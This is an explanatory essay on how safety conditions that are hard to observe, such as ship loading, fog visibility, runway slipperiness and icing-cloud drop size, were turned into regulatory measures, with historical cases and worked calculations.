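Owners of small coasting vessels told the 1873 commission that a fixed line would send them to the workhouse. By 1890 most shipowners had accepted the idea, but the Earl of Ravensworth raised the remaining objections in the House of Lords. Hansard's *Second Reading* records his view that freeboard did not guarantee seaworthiness, because far more depended on the cargo, its stowage and the strength of the hull. He also expected owners to stop using their own judgement and load to whatever depth the law allowed. Builders, he thought, would produce long, narrow ships that satisfied the rule but sank in heavy seas, and British ships would lose cargoes abroad to foreign rivals that had no line to obey.

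The government conceded that a correctly loaded ship could still be unsafe, but argued that an obviously overloaded one was in danger whatever its other merits. This seems right, though it means that freeboard is a good proxy for safety only if other conditions are met. From 1906 the rules included some of these conditions, allowing a ship the smallest freeboard only if its hatches and other openings met set standards. A committee later proposed a full list.

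Ravensworth's worry about builders was also partly justified. Marine Review noted in 1921 that one modern type of ship, built somewhat lighter than full classification required, qualified for the minimum freeboard only because the regulations set a low strength standard. Parliament required foreign rivals' ships to carry a load line in British ports from 1906, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Samuel Plimsoll and ship safety*.

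### Did fewer ships sink?

Overloading was probably killing many sailors before 1890. Lord Herschell, who introduced the bill in the Lords, cited an inquiry into 65 missing ships that attributed 30 of the losses, or 46%, to overloading. If overloading caused the same share of the 944 deaths on missing ships over eight years, it killed 434 people. Herschell warned that this figure was not strictly accurate, because the 65 ships might not be typical of the rest.

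It is much harder to say how many deaths the line prevented. Carter, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of life at sea from shipping British coal since 1890*, found that nobody had systematically monitored the effect of the new rules. Deaths in the coal trade stayed high after 1890. They later fell, but steamers were also replacing sailing ships, which were far more dangerous, and communications were improving. A loading rule may even increase losses. *Safety regulation at sea* (2000) concluded that an earlier British ban on carrying timber on deck in winter had done so, possibly because owners turned to riskier ways of earning the same money.

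The best natural test came in 1906, when the Board of Trade let most ships load deeper. The Board cited better construction and new types of ship, though competition from German tables that allowed deeper loading also played a part. If the old line had been only just safe, losses should have risen. But they fell from 201 ships in the four years before the change to 144 in the four years after, and the number of seamen washed overboard fell from 257 to 163, according to Hansard (1911). Critics replied with the figures for 1912, when one seaman in 76 died, against one in 106 the year before. But the 1912 figures included the *Titanic*, which did not sink from overloading. Neither comparison allows for weather or the age of the fleet.

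Two ships whose freeboard the Board had reduced were lost in 1912. One court of inquiry blamed the first loss on insufficient freeboard, and another called the second ship's freeboard dangerously small but did not blame it for the sinking. A government committee reviewed the same evidence and decided that freeboard had nothing to do with either loss, as Marine Review recounts. They disagreed about whether the tables put the line in the right place, which evidence about ships can help answer. They could not have had this disagreement under the 1876 Act, because it set no common line.

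## How did fog become a number that pilots could use?

Visibility is a distance, but it is harder to measure than a ship's freeboard because it depends on who is looking, what they are looking for and how bright the surroundings are, as well as on the fog. In the 1940s and 1950s, engineers found a way to calculate it from the readings of an instrument beside the runway. The result is called runway visual range (RVR), and pilots may not normally begin certain landings unless it is above a set minimum.

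Airports used to rely on weather observers, who reported the greatest distance at which they could make out the outlines of landmarks against the sky. Their estimates differed, and nobody could check them afterwards. In 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Administration, which regulated American civil aviation, asked the National Bureau of Standards for a visibility meter that airports could use routinely. A technical history from NIST, as the Bureau is now called, records how the meter developed.

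### How much light survives

The Bureau built a transmissometer, which measures how much light from a lamp of constant brightness reaches a receiver a known distance away, often 500 feet (152 m) in the early instruments. Fog droplets scatter light out of the beam, and in even fog each metre removes the same fraction of the remaining light. The share that gets through a path of length b is therefore exp(−sb), where s is the extinction coefficient, a measure of how quickly the fog weakens light. If 47% of the light gets through 152 m of fog, s is about 5 per kilometre.

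A pilot needs a distance, not a coefficient. Koschmieder worked out how to convert one into the other in 1924, for a black object seen against the horizon. Fog between the observer and the object scatters daylight towards the observer, so the object looks paler the farther away it is, until it merges with the sky. Its contrast with the sky at distance x is exp(−sx). The observer loses sight of it when the contrast falls to e, the smallest contrast they can see, which gives Koschmieder's law for the visual range V:

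V = ln(1/e) / s

In the summer of 1941, the Bureau tested its transmissometer on Nantucket Island in Massachusetts. Observers recorded how far they could see black objects by day and lights by night while the instrument measured the air. The law held, but only with e at 0.055 instead of the accepted 0.02. In fog with s = 5 per kilometre, the old value gives a visual range of ln(50)/5, about 780 m, and the new one gives about 580 m. The 200 m difference comes entirely from the changed assumption about the observer.

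The old value came from nineteenth-century laboratory work on light, and NIST found no sign that it was based on a field experiment. It suited a person trying to detect a large object whose position they already knew, but weather observers had the harder task of recognising the object. Observers at Nantucket took the visual range as the distance to the farthest mark that still looked square, although they could often see one or two more beyond it as shapeless smudges.

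This difference in task explains only part of the gap. In a later test, observers could detect a mark about 9% farther away than they could recognise its shape, which implies a detection threshold of about 0.04. The Nantucket marks were also smaller than the objects used to derive the 0.02 figure, and outdoor backgrounds are less even than laboratory ones. Other field studies supported a value near 0.05, the threshold the World Meteorological Organization now recommends.

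Because the law uses the logarithm of e, changing e from 0.055 to 0.05 lengthens the visual range by only about 3%. Meteorologists could therefore disagree a little about the eye's contrast threshold and still report nearly the same distance. An error in s matters much more, since doubling s halves the range.

### Lamps and background light

Pilots landing in fog look mainly for lights. A light fades for two reasons: the fog scatters it, and the beam spreads out as it travels. Allard's law, published in 1876, combines the two:

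E = I · exp(−sV) / V²

Here I is the intensity of the lamp in candelas, and E is the least light, in lux, that must reach the eye for a person to see the lamp. Engineers can't rearrange the equation to give V directly, so they use tables or have a computer find V by trial and error.

The eye needs far more light to pick out a lamp against a bright background. ICAO's *Manual of Runway Visual Range Observing and Reporting Practices* (2005), from the UN agency for civil aviation, uses thresholds of 0.0001 lux for a normal day and 0.000001 lux for a normal night in its worked examples. With those thresholds, the fog from the Nantucket calculation (s = 5 per kilometre) gives these visual ranges:

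| What the pilot looks for | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Black object against the sky | 580 m | not usable |
| Lamp of 10,000 candelas | 940 m | 1,640 m |
| Lamp of 1,000 candelas | 640 m | 1,280 m |
| Lamp of 100 candelas | 380 m | 940 m |

The same fog can therefore have many visual ranges. To calculate the right one, an airport has to know the lamp setting and the brightness of the background as well as s. Automatic systems calculate a distance from each law and report the longer one, because by day a black object may be visible from farther away than a weak lamp.

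By day in this fog, making a lamp ten times brighter, from 1,000 to 10,000 candelas, adds only 300 m to the distance at which pilots can see it. ICAO also warns that the actual gain may be smaller than calculated, because strong lamps light up the fog around them and can dazzle pilots.

### One airfield, several visibilities

The Nantucket tests also showed that fog was so uneven that a short beam of light could represent visibility in a small area, such as the approach to a runway, but not across a whole district, which was what weather observers reported.

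Fog at the airfield in Arcata, California, could be so uneven that a single visibility figure would have given pilots little information about the runway. The US military and the Civil Aeronautics Administration ran an experimental station there from 1946 to 1950, where engineers mainly studied ways to clear fog and arrange approach lights. They had also placed transmissometers along the runway and approach. At 8:56 one morning, simultaneous visibility values from instruments and observers around the airfield ranged from 1,200 to 8,400 feet. Ten minutes later, they ranged from 1,400 to 2,600 feet.

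The Berlin airlift made this problem urgent. So many aircraft were flying supplies into the blockaded city that a pilot who missed an approach had to return to base without a second try. In November 1948 G. H. Stocker, the station's meteorologist, proposed placing transmissometers in the approach and touchdown zones to measure visibility where pilots needed it. The Air Force's weather service agreed and asked for the instruments to be sent to Berlin, but the Air Force could not maintain them there and used human observers instead.

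Arcata had more success. In 1949 regulators allowed Southwest Airways to land there with visibility as low as a quarter of a mile and a cloud ceiling as low as 100 feet, as long as the transmissometers and other landing aids were working. The permission ended when the station closed in 1950. Until then, the airline could use a wider operating envelope because it could show when conditions were within that envelope.

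Washington National Airport began using a transmissometer near the touchdown zone in December 1952. Visibility changed too fast for the weather observer to pass on each reading, so engineers put a dial in the control tower. Pilots had missed 63 of 983 approaches (6.4%) in poor weather during the preceding year. Over the next 15 months, they missed 36 of 838 (4.3%).

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. The weather also differed between the periods, and NIST accepts that other causes could explain some or all of the improvement. The figures are encouraging, but they measure completed approaches, and an approach can be completed without being safe.

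Researchers then compared ground reports with what pilots saw on 468 approaches in bad weather, mostly at MacArthur Field in New York State. When there was low cloud, pilots first saw the start of the runway from closer than the reported visibility in 91% of cases. The average gap was 2,100 feet by day and 5,400 feet at night. Agreement was much better in fog that had formed over cooling ground, though individual reports could still be very inaccurate. A pilot descending through cloud looks down along a slope, and an instrument that measures a level path near the ground cannot reproduce that view.

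### Newark and the landing categories

By mid-1955 engineers had planned a system for Newark Airport that reported runway visual range (RVR) instead of ordinary visibility. They preferred RVR because some European airports already reported it and it was closer to what pilots saw. Another reason was that RVR took bright runway lights into account, so airlines could land in denser fog without a lower official visibility minimum.

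The engineers fixed the lamp intensity at 10,000 candelas and chose one eye threshold for day and another for night. They had to choose the thresholds by judgement because flight tests had produced values that differed by several orders of magnitude. An international lighting commission independently recommended similar values in the same year. This agreement made the values a reasonable convention, though it did not prove them right, since both groups could have made the same mistake.

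Newark set its landing minimum at an RVR of 2,600 feet. In early 1957 the airlines complained that the calibration was too conservative and asked for a review. A working group found the evidence contradictory and left the calibration alone. Someone at the meeting suggested that if the airlines wanted to land in denser fog, the authorities should lower the minimum instead. The authorities later lowered it to 2,000 feet for airports with suitable lights, though only Newark qualified at the time.

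Lowering the minimum was a better solution than changing the calibration. If the engineers had adjusted the thresholds to make the reported numbers larger, pilots would have landed in thicker fog under an unchanged limit of 2,600 feet, and nobody could have compared new landings with old ones. Lowering the minimum also let pilots land in thicker fog, but everyone could see that the authorities had accepted more risk.

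Regulators later set RVR minimums for categories of landing. ICAO's manual gives the commonly accepted minimum for Category I, the least demanding kind of precision approach, as 550 to 1,200 m, depending on the lights. The minimum is 350 m for Category II, and 300 m and 100 m for two grades of Category III. Another page of the manual, amended in 2018, lists lower boundaries between categories, including 300 m and 175 m. Authorities can move these boundaries as aircraft and landing aids improve, without changing the definition of RVR.

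Lower minimums required different instruments. *Methods of Modifying the Transmissometer System* (Douglas, 1964) explains that a 500-foot beam loses so much light in dense fog that very little reaches the receiver. The receiver produced thousands of pulses a minute in clear air but could produce as few as one every 13 seconds at a night-time RVR of 1,000 feet, about the lowest value it could report. Halving the path to 250 feet lowered that limit to about 550 feet, but the shorter beam sampled less of the fog and was less accurate when the fog was thin.

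Britain showed that an airport could report RVR without a transmissometer. From the autumn of 1951, members of Heathrow's fire and rescue service took turns in a caravan near the end of the runway, counting black-and-white markers by day and flares at night. Engineers had worked out how each flare count corresponded to what a pilot would see. The method had advantages, since a person's eyes adjust to twilight and look through more air than a transmissometer's short beam does. But nobody could check a lone observer's count, and the duty took firefighters away from their posts in the weather when crashes were most likely. ICAO now requires instruments for Category II and III landings.

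### A standard pilot

ICAO defines runway visual range (RVR) as the distance over which a pilot on the runway's centre line can see its markings or lights. This distance is calculated rather than observed from the runway. The calculation assumes a reference observer, an imaginary pilot whose eyes are 5 m above the runway, who can no longer see a dark object when its contrast falls to 0.05, and whose threshold for seeing lights depends only on the background. Hardly any real pilot matches this description. For example, the median height of the cockpit window on US commercial aircraft in 1994 was about 3.6 m.

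The mismatch does little harm, because everyone uses the same imaginary pilot. An airline, a controller and an accident investigator can calculate the same RVR from the same readings, even if none of them would see exactly that far. Engineers can create a metric for a condition that depends on an observer by fixing the observer by definition and measuring everything else.

The place and time of measurement also need definitions. Without them, the readings at Arcata would have given a different answer for each instrument. ICAO puts the main measuring point about 300 m along the runway from its start, no more than 120 m to the side and about 2.5 m above the ground. Category II landings need another point near the middle of the runway, and Category III normally needs a third near the far end. For reports to pilots who are about to land, the system averages readings over one minute and rounds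 the result down, in steps of 25 m for values up to 400 m.

A definition alone would not have been enough, because engineers could have chosen an observer with e at 0.02, and every airport would have agreed on distances about a third too long. The Nantucket trials and the later flight tests matched the imaginary pilot to real people, although the match was much looser for lights at night than for dark objects by day. The landing minimums then gave airports a reason to keep the instruments working and pilots a reason to care about the result.

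### What the number leaves out

Runway visual range (RVR) does not account for rain on the windscreen, cockpit lighting or pilot fatigue. Nor does it account for the windscreen itself, although research reprinted by ICAO suggests that a pilot looking through one needs 1.5 to 2.5 times as much light to see a lamp. Patchy fog also remains a problem, since one instrument can show 2,000 m while another, 1,500 m down the runway, shows 500 m.

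The imaginary pilot is also standing still and knows where to look. A real pilot is landing at 200 feet (61 m) per second. If the RVR is 350 m and the pilot takes two seconds to find a light, the aircraft is only about 230 m from it by then.

NIST was more worried about the night threshold. Engineers had chosen it before airports installed rows of powerful lights along the centre line and in the touchdown zone. These lights make the fog glow, and according to the history, the threshold should then be 10 to 20 times higher. ICAO's manual expresses a similar doubt about the densest fogs at night with the lights at full power.

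A difference in the threshold could affect whether a pilot may land. In fog with s = 30 per kilometre, ICAO's table gives a night-time range of 373 m for a lamp of 10,000 candelas. A threshold ten times higher reduces the range to 309 m. The airport would round these down to 350 m and 300 m, and only the first meets the Category II minimum of 350 m.

To offset such errors, airports round down and assume that the lamps are old and dirty. ICAO says it is now widely accepted that RVR has kept low-visibility flying safe for decades. That is a fair summary of experience, but landing aids and lights improved over the same period, so nobody knows how much of the safety is due to RVR.

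### Why a camera needs its own trials

Cameras also fail in fog and glare, but a developer of automated vehicles could reuse only part of RVR to set a limit for them. The extinction coefficient transfers because it describes the air, so a transmissometer gives the same value whether a person or a camera is looking. The thresholds and lamp intensity don't transfer, because they are specific to human eyes and runway lights.

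The lamps alone could make RVR dangerously misleading on a road. At night in fog with s = 5 per kilometre, an airport with its lamps at 10,000 candelas would calculate an RVR of 1,640 m. A broken-down car with no lights on is much harder to see than a runway lamp, and the RVR doesn't show when a camera would detect it.

The developer would have to repeat the Nantucket trials with its own system in place of the observers. It could put a dark car at known distances in fog of known density and record how far away the software can recognise it. If the software needs a contrast of 0.2, Koschmieder's law gives a daytime range in the same fog of ln(5)/5 km, or about 320 m. If an update raises the required contrast to 0.3, the range falls to about 240 m. One set of trials could serve every airport for decades because human eyesight has not changed since 1941, but a developer would have to check its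 system's threshold after every update that affected recognition. It would also need separate trials for pedestrians, road signs and anything else the car must recognise.

Washington's engineers tried something similar in the early 1950s, when they put a television camera at the end of the runway and compared what one observer saw on the screen with what another saw beside the camera. The screen showed objects fairly well by day, but it misrepresented lights near the limit of visibility, and the engineers dropped the idea. Modern cameras are far better, so this result is not evidence against them. Comparing the two views is still a sound test, because a camera and a person are most likely to disagree when the target is only just visible.

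Location is another difficulty. An airport can cover a runway with two or three instruments because every landing uses the same strip of ground. A car may be many kilometres from the nearest instrument, and at Arcata the readings differed sevenfold within a single airfield.

Glare needs a different measure. Under Koschmieder's law, a black object against the sky has the same visual range in every direction, wherever the sun is. This does not hold when the background is the ground, as it often is for a driver. NIST calculates that on an overcast day, objects against the ground are typically visible at 0.3 to 0.6 times the range of a black object against the sky, but at less than a tenth of that range when a low sun shines through haze. A transmissometer would give the same reading in every direction. Airports have not solved this problem. They point their background-light sensors away from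 direct sunlight, so a pilot landing towards a low sun cannot see as far as the reported RVR.

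## Why was a runway friction number replaced by a table of described conditions?

Pilots landing in bad weather need to know how slippery the runway is as well as how far they can see. For decades, airports drove a test vehicle along the runway and reported a friction number to two decimal places. The number was easy to get, but it was a poor predictor of aircraft braking. Airports now describe what is lying on the runway and use a table to turn the description into a code from 0 to 6.

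Standing water, slush, snow, frost and ice all count as runway contamination. On a dry runway, the wheel brakes provide most of the stopping force, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Southwest Airlines Flight 1248, N471WN*. But the tyres' grip on the runway limits that force, so if the grip halves, the brakes need twice the distance. When grip is low, the aircraft depends more on reverse thrust, in which the engines direct air forwards, and on spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to add drag and press the wheels onto the runway.

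### The friction vehicle

Airports use two main kinds of friction tester. A decelerometer records how sharply a vehicle slows when its driver brakes. Continuous equipment runs a test wheel along the runway and records the resistance as it goes. Both produce a friction coefficient, the horizontal force on the wheel divided by the weight pressing it down.

Manufacturers developed runway friction devices to help airports maintain their runways, not to predict landings, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Runway Overrun and Collision, Southwest Airlines Flight 1248* (2007). A conversion table from ICAO reflected the hope that one reading could do both. A reading of 0.40 or more meant "good" braking, 0.30 to 0.35 meant "medium", and 0.25 or less meant "poor". The band for "medium to good" ran only from 0.36 to 0.39, so a difference of a few hundredths could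 change what a pilot expected.

An aircraft is much heavier and faster than a test vehicle, so its braking coefficient is lower. In practice it is about half the vehicle's reading, according to *Winter Operations, Friction Measurements and Conditions for Friction Predictions* (2011), a study by the Accident Investigation Board Norway. But in some weather and on some surfaces the two coefficients differ by much more, so halving the vehicle's reading does not reliably give the aircraft's coefficient.

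Norwegian airports have measured friction on winter runways since 1950. The Accident Investigation Board Norway (AIBN) reviewed 30 accidents and incidents on slippery runways reported over about ten years and found that the aircraft's braking had not matched the measured or estimated friction. It attributed the differences to the weather, runway treatment, how crews operated the aircraft, the regulations, and uncertainty in the measurements.

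Moisture adds to that uncertainty. The FAA, in guidance quoted by the NTSB, considered friction tests reliable in up to an inch of dry snow, but only up to an eighth of an inch of wet snow or slush. Most Norwegian airports lie along a coast where the temperature keeps crossing the freezing point, so snow that was dry when the vehicle tested it may be wet when an aircraft lands.

AIBN's 30 cases show how a doubtful number became more dangerous as people relied on it more. Captains once treated the friction coefficient as advice and used it cautiously. Airlines then gave them cockpit computers that used the coefficient to calculate a landing distance or a maximum landing weight. Crews also lost their personal briefing from a weather office. People came to use friction values as "scientific truths", in AIBN's words, without comparing them with other signs such as the weather. The cases can't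 show how often friction readings mislead, because AIBN collected only landings that had gone wrong.

### A common index for every vehicle

Different friction testers also gave different readings on the same surface, partly because makers designed and calibrated them differently. In January 1996 a group that grew to 30 organisations from 12 countries began joint winter trials. They wanted to create a single friction index that any airport could report, whatever device it owned, and to link it to aircraft braking.

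The trials achieved the first aim by leading to a published standard for converting readings from different devices to one scale, the International Runway Friction Index. But when the NTSB reported in 2007, nobody had extended the index to aircraft braking or shown that it predicted landing performance, so pilots had no table for converting it into a landing distance.

Canada had gone further with a simpler approach. It used only decelerometers, tested real aircraft on winter surfaces, and published recommended landing distances for each reading. By 2007, Canadian airports had been reporting friction this way for about 30 years. The FAA still maintained that nobody could predict an aircraft's braking from a friction survey.

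The NTSB agreed with the FAA about thin snow, partly because Canadian readings on loose snow no more than 3 mm deep ranged from 0.16 to 0.76. On ICAO's table, the lowest of these would rate as "poor" and the highest as "good". This range doesn't by itself show that the device was wrong, because some thin snow may be much more slippery than other thin snow, and the description "thin snow" doesn't record that difference. Showing that the device is wrong requires comparing its reading with an aircraft's braking on the same surface.

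### The overrun at Midway

After an accident in Chicago, investigators could compare measured runway friction with an aircraft's actual braking. On 8 December 2005 a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 landed at Midway Airport in snow, ran off the end of the runway and hit a car on the road outside, killing a child. About 30 minutes earlier, just after ploughs had cleared the runway, airport staff had measured its friction at 0.67, which a Canadian expert later equated with a bare, dry surface. Just after the accident they measured 0.40, still "good" in ICAO's table. The NTSB calculated from the flight recorder that the aircraft's braking had been about five times worse than on a bare, dry runway.

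The friction reading did not cause the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilots' late use of reverse thrust. It calculated that full reverse thrust, applied promptly and held until the aircraft stopped, would have left 271 feet of runway. The pilots had planned the landing using other pilots' reports of good or fair braking on the first half of the runway and poor braking on the second.

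The crew's cockpit computer could not accept a mixed report. According to the FAA, the first officer tried "fair" for the whole runway, which gave a margin of 560 feet, and then "poor", which gave 40 feet. Company policy required the crew to plan for "poor", and with that night's tailwind they would have had to divert. But neither word corresponded to a fixed level of braking. If the airline had used the figures Boeing recommended, the computer would have shown the aircraft running off the end even with "fair".

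The FAA had set no standard, so each manufacturer or airline decided how much braking a word like "fair" implied. Two crews in the same type of aircraft could read the same report and reach opposite decisions about whether to land. The NTSB asked the FAA to set a minimum standard linking reports to braking, and to issue guidance on how to make and interpret them. FAA (2017) lists the Runway Condition Assessment Matrix as the agency's response to the request for guidance.

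### From a description to a landing distance

A committee of regulators and industry representatives designed the matrix. *FAA Aircraft Braking Performance Technical Working Group Report and Recommendations* (Hovan, Jones and colleagues, 2019) explains that the committee arranged the available methods in layers because each had known weaknesses. A description of the surface gives a reasonably cautious first estimate. A friction reading can then indicate that braking may be worse than the description suggests. The last check is what pilots experience when they land, which the committee considered the most reliable.

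An inspector divides the runway into thirds and, for each third, names the contaminant, records its depth and estimates how much of the surface it covers. A contaminant that covers less than a quarter of the runway may not need a code. Otherwise, the inspector reads the first code directly from the table. The UK regulator, the CAA, calls this step deterministic. Staff may raise or lower the code in light of other information only after this step.

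| Code | What the inspector finds | Pilot's word for the braking | Wheel braking coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Dry | – | – |
| 5 | Frost, or water, slush or snow up to 3 mm deep | Good | Depends on speed |
| 4 | Compacted snow in very cold air | Good to medium | 0.20 |
| 3 | Deeper snow, or compacted snow in milder air | Medium | 0.16 |
| 2 | Deeper slush or standing water | Medium to poor | Depends on speed |
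| 1 | Ice | Poor | 0.08 |
| 0 | Wet ice, or snow or slush on top of ice | Nil, or less than poor | – |

The words in the third column now have definitions. ICAO's *Runway Condition Assessment Matrix (RCAM)* defines "good", for example, as normal deceleration "for the wheel braking effort applied" and normal directional control. The last column gives the braking force as a share of the weight on a braked wheel. Each value is the lowest in its range, and engineers use it to calculate landing distances. "Medium" covers coefficients from 0.16 to just under 0.20, so they use 0.16. Code 0 has no value, and FAA's *AIM* (2023) explains that American airports are not allowed to publish it in a runway condition notice.

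Suppose an inspector finds 2 mm of dry snow on the first third of a runway and 10 mm on the other two. The report reads 5/3/3, and a cautious pilot plans for code 3, which corresponds to a braking coefficient of 0.16. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the aircraft's whole weight rests on braked wheels and nothing else slows it. The aircraft then decelerates at 0.16 × 9.81 = 1.57 metres per second squared. From a touchdown speed of 130 knots (67 metres per second), it needs 67² / (2 × 1.57), or about 1,430 m, to stop. The FAA recommends a safety margin of 15%, which makes the distance about 1,640 m. If 2,000 m of runway remain after touchdown, the pilot can land.

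Then the crew of an aircraft that has just landed reports "poor" braking, and the airport lowers the last two codes to 1. The coefficient falls from 0.16 to 0.08, which doubles the stopping distance to about 2,860 m, so the next pilot must land elsewhere. Real distances are shorter because drag and reverse thrust also slow the aircraft, and airlines take them from the manufacturer's data, but the reasoning is the same. Every crew flying that type of aircraft can now start from the same assumption about braking.

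The matrix came into use in the United States on 1 October 2016. Airports stopped publishing friction values in their notices to pilots, although FAA's *Airport Operators FAQs* says they may still use friction-measuring vehicles to help adjust a code. ICAO adopted the same method for international use as the Global Reporting Format. An ICAO working paper sets out the rule changes this required for airports, which report the code; pilots, who assess the landing; and manufacturers, who supply the performance data.

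### How often do the codes agree with pilots?

The FAA first tried the matrix at airports over two winters, from 2009 to 2011. According to *Takeoff and Landing Performance Assessment Validation Effort* (Subbotin and Gardner, 2013), the trial was meant to check the descriptions against pilots' braking reports and find out whether airports and pilots could use the matrix. The researchers paired each code with a pilot's report that came within the next 30 or 60 minutes. The industry team that reviewed the results recommended that the FAA adopt the matrix, and the trial led to changes in it.

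*TALPA Data Analysis Briefing* (Subbotin, 2017) covers the first national winter, from October 2016 to April 2017, when 1,435 airports filed 136,428 runway reports. Of these, 2,473 had both a code and a pilot's report. In 1,714 (69%), the code matched the pilot's description or was more pessimistic. In the other 759 (31%), the pilot found the runway more slippery than the code implied.

The 31% error rate in the dangerous direction is hard to interpret because pilots seem more likely to report bad braking, or airports more likely to record it. Code 1 made up 7% of all coded reports but 17% of those that came with a pilot's report. The codes may therefore be more accurate on ordinary days than this sample suggests.

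Another problem is that in most cases the pilot's report came before the airport's, unlike in the earlier trial. Inspectors who already knew what the pilot had said could have adjusted their code to agree, which would make the matrix look better than it is. But staff may also have ploughed the runway after a bad report, in which case a higher code could have been correct. The measure also favours low codes. An airport that gave every runway code 1 would score close to 100%, even though its codes would be useless.

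### Weak points in the description

An inspector sees the runway from one place at one time, and snow rarely lies evenly. Staff must also judge when to overrule the table. In Subbotin's data, they raised the code for ice from 1 to 2 or 3 in 32 of 380 cases, possibly because they had spread sand or chemicals, and they may have been right to do so.

Surfaces can also change faster than anyone can inspect them. At Midway, the friction reading fell from 0.67 to 0.40 in little more than half an hour. Rain is worse because, according to Hovan and colleagues, airports cannot yet track changes in water depth over such short periods.

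Pilots' reports are quicker, but they depend on the pilot's experience, the type of aircraft and how the crew slowed it down. A pilot who uses full reverse thrust may feel a strong deceleration even when the tyres have very little grip. The definition of "good" is meant to correct for this by referring only to wheel braking, but the pilot feels the combined effect of the brakes and reverse thrust.

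Even a correct description may not predict braking well. Hovan and colleagues describe two Norwegian studies which found that aircraft sometimes braked worse than the FAA's guidance predicted for the type and depth of contaminant, and an Italian study that found the same when it compared the matrix with pilots' reports. Predictions may be least reliable for wet runways. After examining six accidents, the NTSB argued in 2016 that the standard formula for wet runways was too optimistic and that actual braking may be as low as half the predicted value. Code 5, the best code short of dry, is based on that formula, so a runway rated 5 could still be too slippery for a planned landing.

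The usual reply is that the matrix does not rely on any one of these methods. NTSB's analysis suggests that the snow at Midway was no more than 3 mm deep. If so, the description alone would have given an initial code of 5, "good", which would have been as wrong as the friction vehicle's reading. The pilots' reports of poor braking should then have lowered the code.

### Using the aircraft as the instrument

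An aircraft that has just landed may provide the best measurement of runway friction. Its recorder stores speed, deceleration, brake pressure and engine thrust. Engineers can use these data to work out how much of the slowing came from drag and reverse thrust, and attribute the rest to the wheel brakes. The NTSB did this after the Midway crash. Boeing applied the same analysis to earlier landings that evening and found a measurable fall in the available braking. Hovan and colleagues think the airport or the crew might have decided differently if they had known about it.

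The method works best when the pilot brakes hard enough to reach the limit of the tyres' grip. If the pilot brakes gently, the data show only that the runway had at least as much grip as the braking used. Engineers must also estimate drag and thrust for each type of aircraft, but manufacturers don't share the necessary figures. In FAA research on one business jet, a consistent error in the calculation made the results too variable to use.

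The NTSB first recommended research on such a system in 1982. The FAA objected in 1987 that it might encourage landings on very slippery runways, and that a reading from one type of aircraft would be of little use for another. By 2019 the FAA's working group had accepted that the method was feasible, and two systems were in use. The group considered the data good enough for research, but there was still no independent standard for checking the systems' accuracy, and the group wanted a common standard before pilots relied on the data.

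### What makes a coarse code useful

The 2016–17 figures can't show that the matrix predicts braking better than the test vehicle did, because there are no equivalent figures for friction readings. The stronger argument for the matrix is that it makes claims about aircraft braking. The reading of 0.67 at Midway may have accurately measured how a test vehicle gripped the runway, and the crash did not prove it wrong. An airport that reports a code of 3 is claiming that a braked aircraft wheel can supply braking force equal to at least 16% of the weight on it. If landing data show only 10%, the code was wrong, and someone can correct either that report or the table.

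The code's coarse levels also reflect how little anyone knows about the runway's condition. A computer that receives a friction reading of 0.37 will calculate a landing distance to the nearest foot, although the reading cannot support such precision. The code has only seven levels, but each has a description that an inspector can apply, and codes 1 to 5 also have a braking value or formula that an engineer can test. Words alone were not enough, because pilots had used "fair" and "poor" for years before Midway without an agreed value behind them. A rated scale for AI tasks would need a stated performance at each level for the same reason.

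## What happens when testers can measure a condition but operators cannot?

The size of the water drops in a freezing cloud can determine whether a pilot keeps control of an aircraft. Scientists can measure drop size with instruments on a research aircraft, but an airline crew can't. US regulators still made drop size one of the limits that define which icing clouds an airliner must be able to handle. In 1994 a crew circled for more than half an hour in cloud with drops far above that limit. They had no way of knowing this, and all 68 people on board died.

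### The clouds in Appendix C

Water in a cloud can stay liquid well below 0 °C and then freeze when an aircraft hits it. Since 1964, Appendix C of the US airworthiness rules for airliners (14 CFR Part 25) has described the icing clouds in which a manufacturer must show that a design can fly safely. The FAA's *Appendix C to Part 25* (2016) defines these clouds by three linked variables: the grams of liquid water in a cubic metre of air, the air temperature, and the mean effective diameter of the drops. Roughly half the water is in drops smaller than this diameter and half is in larger ones.

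| Case | Where it applies | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous maximum | Layer cloud, over a standard 17.4 nautical miles | Drops up to 40 microns; water and temperature from curves |
| Intermittent maximum | Heaped cloud, over a standard 2.6 nautical miles | Drops up to 50 microns; water and temperature from curves |
| Take-off maximum | From the ground to 1,500 feet | Drops of 20 microns, 0.35 grams of water per cubic metre, −9 °C at ground level |

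Freezing drizzle has drops of about 50 to 500 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and freezing rain has larger ones, so both lie outside the envelope.

The limits came from hundreds of hours of research flights in the 1940s and 1950s. The curve for layer clouds roughly matches the worst one in a thousand measurements from the eastern United States, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996). Drops that rare measured 46 microns there but 78 microns in layer clouds on the Pacific coast. The researchers also suggested a freezing-rain case with 1,000-micron drops, but the regulators left it out.

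Manufacturers did not have to test the whole envelope either. FAA guidance recommended showing that an aircraft could circle in icing for 45 minutes, but with drops of 22 microns, which is near the middle of the range. The NTSB found that most of the test points the FAA accepted for the ATR 72, the aircraft in the 1994 accident, were not near the envelope's boundaries.

Even the testers' measurements were less exact than the limits suggest. After the accident, engineers used two accepted methods to calculate drop size from the same instrument data, and the results differed by as much as a factor of two. In one test, ice formed behind the protected part of the wing in drops of 57 microns. The other method might have given a size for the same cloud anywhere from about 28 microns, inside the envelope, to 114 microns, far outside it.

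### What "approved for icing" told a crew

The NTSB concluded that ATR 72 crews had no reliable way to tell drops inside the envelope from drops outside it. A small probe outside the captain's window showed whether ice was forming. A vibrating detector under the wing set off a chime and a light when it detected ice, but it could miss large drops close to 0 °C because they might not freeze on it. Forecasters worked from temperature and humidity and did not predict drop size.

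The operating rules made the boundary even less clear. They banned flight into known or forecast severe icing, but exempted airliners certified for icing. Officially, severe icing meant ice that builds up faster than the aircraft's equipment can control. Certification for icing therefore seemed to permit flight in conditions that, by definition, the aircraft could not handle.

Because that definition depended on the aircraft, it also made pilots' warnings hard to use. The captain of an Airbus circling nearby on the day of the accident saw ice build up quickly on the plane's probe and reported the icing as light. The NTSB noted that light icing for a Boeing 727 could be severe for an ATR 72.

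### Roselawn

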